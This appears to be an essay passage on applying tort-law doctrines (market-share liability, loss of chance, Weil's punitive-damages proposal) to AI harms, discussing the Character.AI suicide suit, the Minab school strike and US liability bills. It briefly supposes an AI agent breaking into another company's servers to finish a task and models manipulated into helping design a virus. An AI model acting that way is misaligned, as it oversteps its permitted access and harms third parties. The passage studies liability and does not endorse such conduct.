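Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on proof so that victims can win even when they can't show who injured them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which hunter had fired it. California's highest court held both liable unless one could clear himself, because otherwise two careless people would escape liability and the injured man would get nothing.

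A harder case reached the same court three decades later. Between 1941 and 1971, drug companies sold a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages, and some daughters of women who took it developed cancer years later. Judith Sindell had a malignant bladder tumor. She knew her mother had taken DES, but not which company had made it, and about 200 companies had used the same formula.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California voted 4 to 3 to let Sindell's case go ahead. The court wouldn't apply the rule for the two hunters unchanged, because the company that made her mother's pills might not be among the five defendants. Instead, it held that a plaintiff who sues companies with a substantial share of the market can collect from each in proportion to its share, unless a company proves that it couldn't have made the pills. One manufacturer had already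 left the case by showing that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born.

To see why this might be fair, suppose a company sold 10% of the DES and 1,000 women each lost $1 million. The company would pay each woman $100,000, or $100 million in total. About 100 of the women would have mothers who took its pills, and those women would have lost roughly $100 million. The company would therefore pay for about as much harm as it caused, although most of the money would go to women whose mothers took other companies' pills.

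The dissenting judges objected that a company would have to pay a woman even if it very probably had not caused her cancer. They also complained that the majority hadn't said how large a "substantial" share was, and that companies that could be sued in California might pay for those that couldn't. The majority answered that juries often have to divide responsibility imprecisely.

Market-share liability works for DES because every company's pills were equally dangerous, but AI models differ in how dangerous they are. One company's model may refuse to help anyone design a virus, while another's can be manipulated into helping. If both had the same number of users, market-share liability would charge the two companies equally and give the careful one little reward for its care. A court could weight the shares by how dangerous each model was, but it would then need the kind of evidence that was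 missing in the first place.

### Paying for a lost chance

Another remedy comes from medical malpractice law. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), doctors in Washington State diagnosed a man's lung cancer about six months late, which reduced his chance of surviving for five years from 39% to 25%. He died. His family would normally have lost because he would probably have died anyway, but the state's highest court let a jury hear the case. Courts that accept such claims often treat the lost chance as the injury. Under that approach, the family would receive 14% of the full damages for his death. Britain's highest court rejected a similar claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

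The courts normally award damages only after the patient has suffered the bad outcome. They still don't compensate a pure risk, so they haven't adopted the view of some philosophers that a risk is itself a harm.

Loss of chance could be useful when an AI company fails to pass on a warning. Suppose a company learns that someone is using its model to design a virus. Calling health officials immediately would give them a 40% chance of stopping the outbreak, but the company waits a week and the virus spreads. The company could argue that the outbreak would probably have happened anyway. Under loss of chance, it would still owe 40% of the damages if it had a duty to warn, though victims would receive the full amount owed only if the company could pay it.

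Proportional liability extends this idea to everyone who might be a victim. Each of the 140 cancer patients would receive about 29% of $1 million, or $286,000, and the factory would pay for the $40 million of harm it did, which gives it the right incentive. But the 40 people it hurt would get less than a third of their losses, and the other 100 would get the same amount for a disease the factory didn't cause.

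Britain briefly applied a version of this approach to mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), its highest court held that each employer who had exposed a worker to asbestos owed only its own share of the damages. Many of these employers no longer existed, so workers and their families faced large shortfalls. Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma within months and made each responsible employer liable for the full amount.

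### A farmer and 0.38% of the emissions

Lliuya asked RWE to pay 0.38% of the cost of protecting his house, or roughly €17,000, because the company had produced about that share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions since the Industrial Revolution, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*. That implies a total cost of about €4.5 million.

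The Higher Regional Court in Hamm allowed his appeal to proceed in 2017, sent judges and experts to Peru in 2022, and ruled in May 2025. It rejected much of what the Essen court had said about causation. It held that, on the facts he alleged, RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the danger, even though others had also polluted. It also rejected the argument that RWE's share was too small to matter, because that share should be compared with those of other emitters, and one study ranked RWE 42nd among the world's largest carbon producers. The judges added that the company could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, and that its government permits didn't oblige a neighbor to put up with the harm.

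The judges accepted in principle that a court could trace the danger to one company, but they dismissed Lliuya's case because the danger was too small. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at 1%. Lliuya wanted the court to multiply this figure by two to four because global warming is making the mountains less stable, but the judges said the result would still be below 5%.

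The judgment may be less of a breakthrough than climate campaigners hoped. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out that the court's remarks on liability aren't binding, because it didn't need them to decide the case. RWE (2025) warned that making German companies liable for global climate change would have unforeseeable consequences for the country's industry. A company could make the same complaint about AI, since a developer liable for a share of every harm it contributed to would have no idea how much it might have to pay.

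The court's reasoning also relies on the fact that a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whichever power station emits it, so scientists can work out each company's share. Nobody can do that for AI risk, because a company with 20% of the world's AI chips isn't responsible for 20% of the danger if it uses them to run a harmless translation service.

### Larger penalties for smaller accidents

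Weil thinks AI harms are often easier to trace than climate damage, because a specific company trained the system and a specific person or organization deployed it. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), a summary of a longer law article, he is more worried about two other obstacles to holding companies liable. First, victims usually have to prove that the company was careless, and building a dangerous system doesn't by itself count as carelessness under current law. Second, in the worst cases the company couldn't pay, or nobody would be left to sue it.

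Weil would deal with the first obstacle through strict liability, which makes a company pay for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Courts already apply this to abnormally dangerous activities, and he thinks they could treat training unpredictable AI systems as one.

For the second, he proposes larger punitive damages for smaller accidents that are related to a disaster too big to insure. In his follow-up, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he says the aim is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, which makes the expected damage $10 billion. If the model is also likely to cause about 20 smaller, related accidents, a court could add $500 million to the damages for each. The company would then face the full $10 billion in advance,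 while it still existed.

The penalty would apply only if preventing the small accident would also help prevent the large one. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers to finish a task, the fix might well make a loss of control less likely. The penalty would not apply to a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong refund. The attack on Hugging Face, which had a known victim and culprit, seems to be the kind of incident Weil has in mind.

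The proposal neatly charges for risk without calling it an injury, but it depends on the kind of probability estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can supply. If the chance of disaster were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the extra penalty for each accident would fall from $500 million to $5 million, and a judge would have to guess which figure to use.

Weil acknowledges other limits. Judges now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent lets them award damages for a disaster that hasn't happened, so legislatures would probably have to act. The method also fails if the disaster comes without smaller accidents first. In reply to a reader, he accepted that companies might learn to eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the large one. That would be the worst outcome, since the small accidents also serve as warnings. He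 suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that they would have to satisfy an insurer before training or releasing a risky model.

### A dead teenager and a bombed school

When the victims of an AI system can be identified, few people deny that they were harmed. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology.

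Neither company disputed that the boy had died. Character.AI expressed sorrow, added a notice directing users to a suicide hotline, and argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected it from liability for what its chatbots wrote. Google answered that it was a separate company and hadn't designed or run the app. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case against both companies continue. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused the death.

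Causation would have been difficult to prove at trial, because a suicide usually has more than one cause and a jury can't observe what the boy would have done without the app. A product can be safe for nearly everyone and still kill some of its users, so the factory lawyer's argument would not have settled the question, even though Character.AI could fairly have said that most of its users came to no harm. Futurism reported in October 2026 that the company had gone bankrupt, which may leave future plaintiffs with little to collect even if they prove their case.

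The second dispute is about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children during the war that began in February 2026. The American military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir that helped it hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

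Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Either answer may be accurate. If planners without AI would have worked from the same old records and chosen the same target, the AI made no difference to the school. But planners who had to pick targets by hand would have chosen fewer, and someone might have had time to notice the children. Outsiders can't tell which is true while the records are secret.

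Blaming the old intelligence does not clear the software either. Each of the campers' fires was enough to burn the cabin, but an outdated record does not lead to deaths if someone checks it. If the strike needed both a bad record and a hurried check, each was a but-for cause, and so was anything that caused the hurry. Amodei's point about the human decision is relevant to who deserves the most blame, but a person can make the final decision and still rely on the software's recommendation.

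### Bills on developer liability

By the fall of 2026, many American politicians wanted to use liability to make AI safer. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks preferred existing liability law to new rules. She adds that few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent goes rogue, partly because both the developer and the user shape what it does.

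Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle it:

- The AI LEAD Act, which senators Hawley and Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so that injured people could sue as they would over a defective toy (Senator Josh Hawley's office makes the comparison). A business that merely deploys a system could ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).
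- A Senate draft from September 2026 would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- A bill from senators Hawley and Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both criminal and civil law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
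- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

None of these appears to have become law. Strict liability has also gained support, though Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it could hold back open-source AI. Strict liability would spare victims from proving that a company was careless, but not from proving that its system caused the harm, so it would not help the hospitals with a 29% chance of having a claim.

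An Illinois bill from February 2026, SB 3444, would instead protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" if they published safety plans and didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Critical harms are those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A company that published its safety plans and was careless but not reckless could therefore be liable for 50 deaths but not for 150.

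OpenAI supported the bill, saying that its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Munis (2026) reports both statements in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, where experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass and Weil described its approach as "pretty indefensible". Supporters of such a bill cannot be denying that AI might injure people on a huge scale, since the bill sets the number of injuries needed to qualify for protection.

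Liability could also make harm harder to trace, because a company that expects to pay for every incident it reports has a reason to report fewer incidents and store fewer records of what its agents do. President Trump's AI task force warned developers in October 2026 that they must disclose incidents immediately, but it didn't specify the penalty. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require companies to test advanced models before release, but its system for reporting incidents would be voluntary, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).
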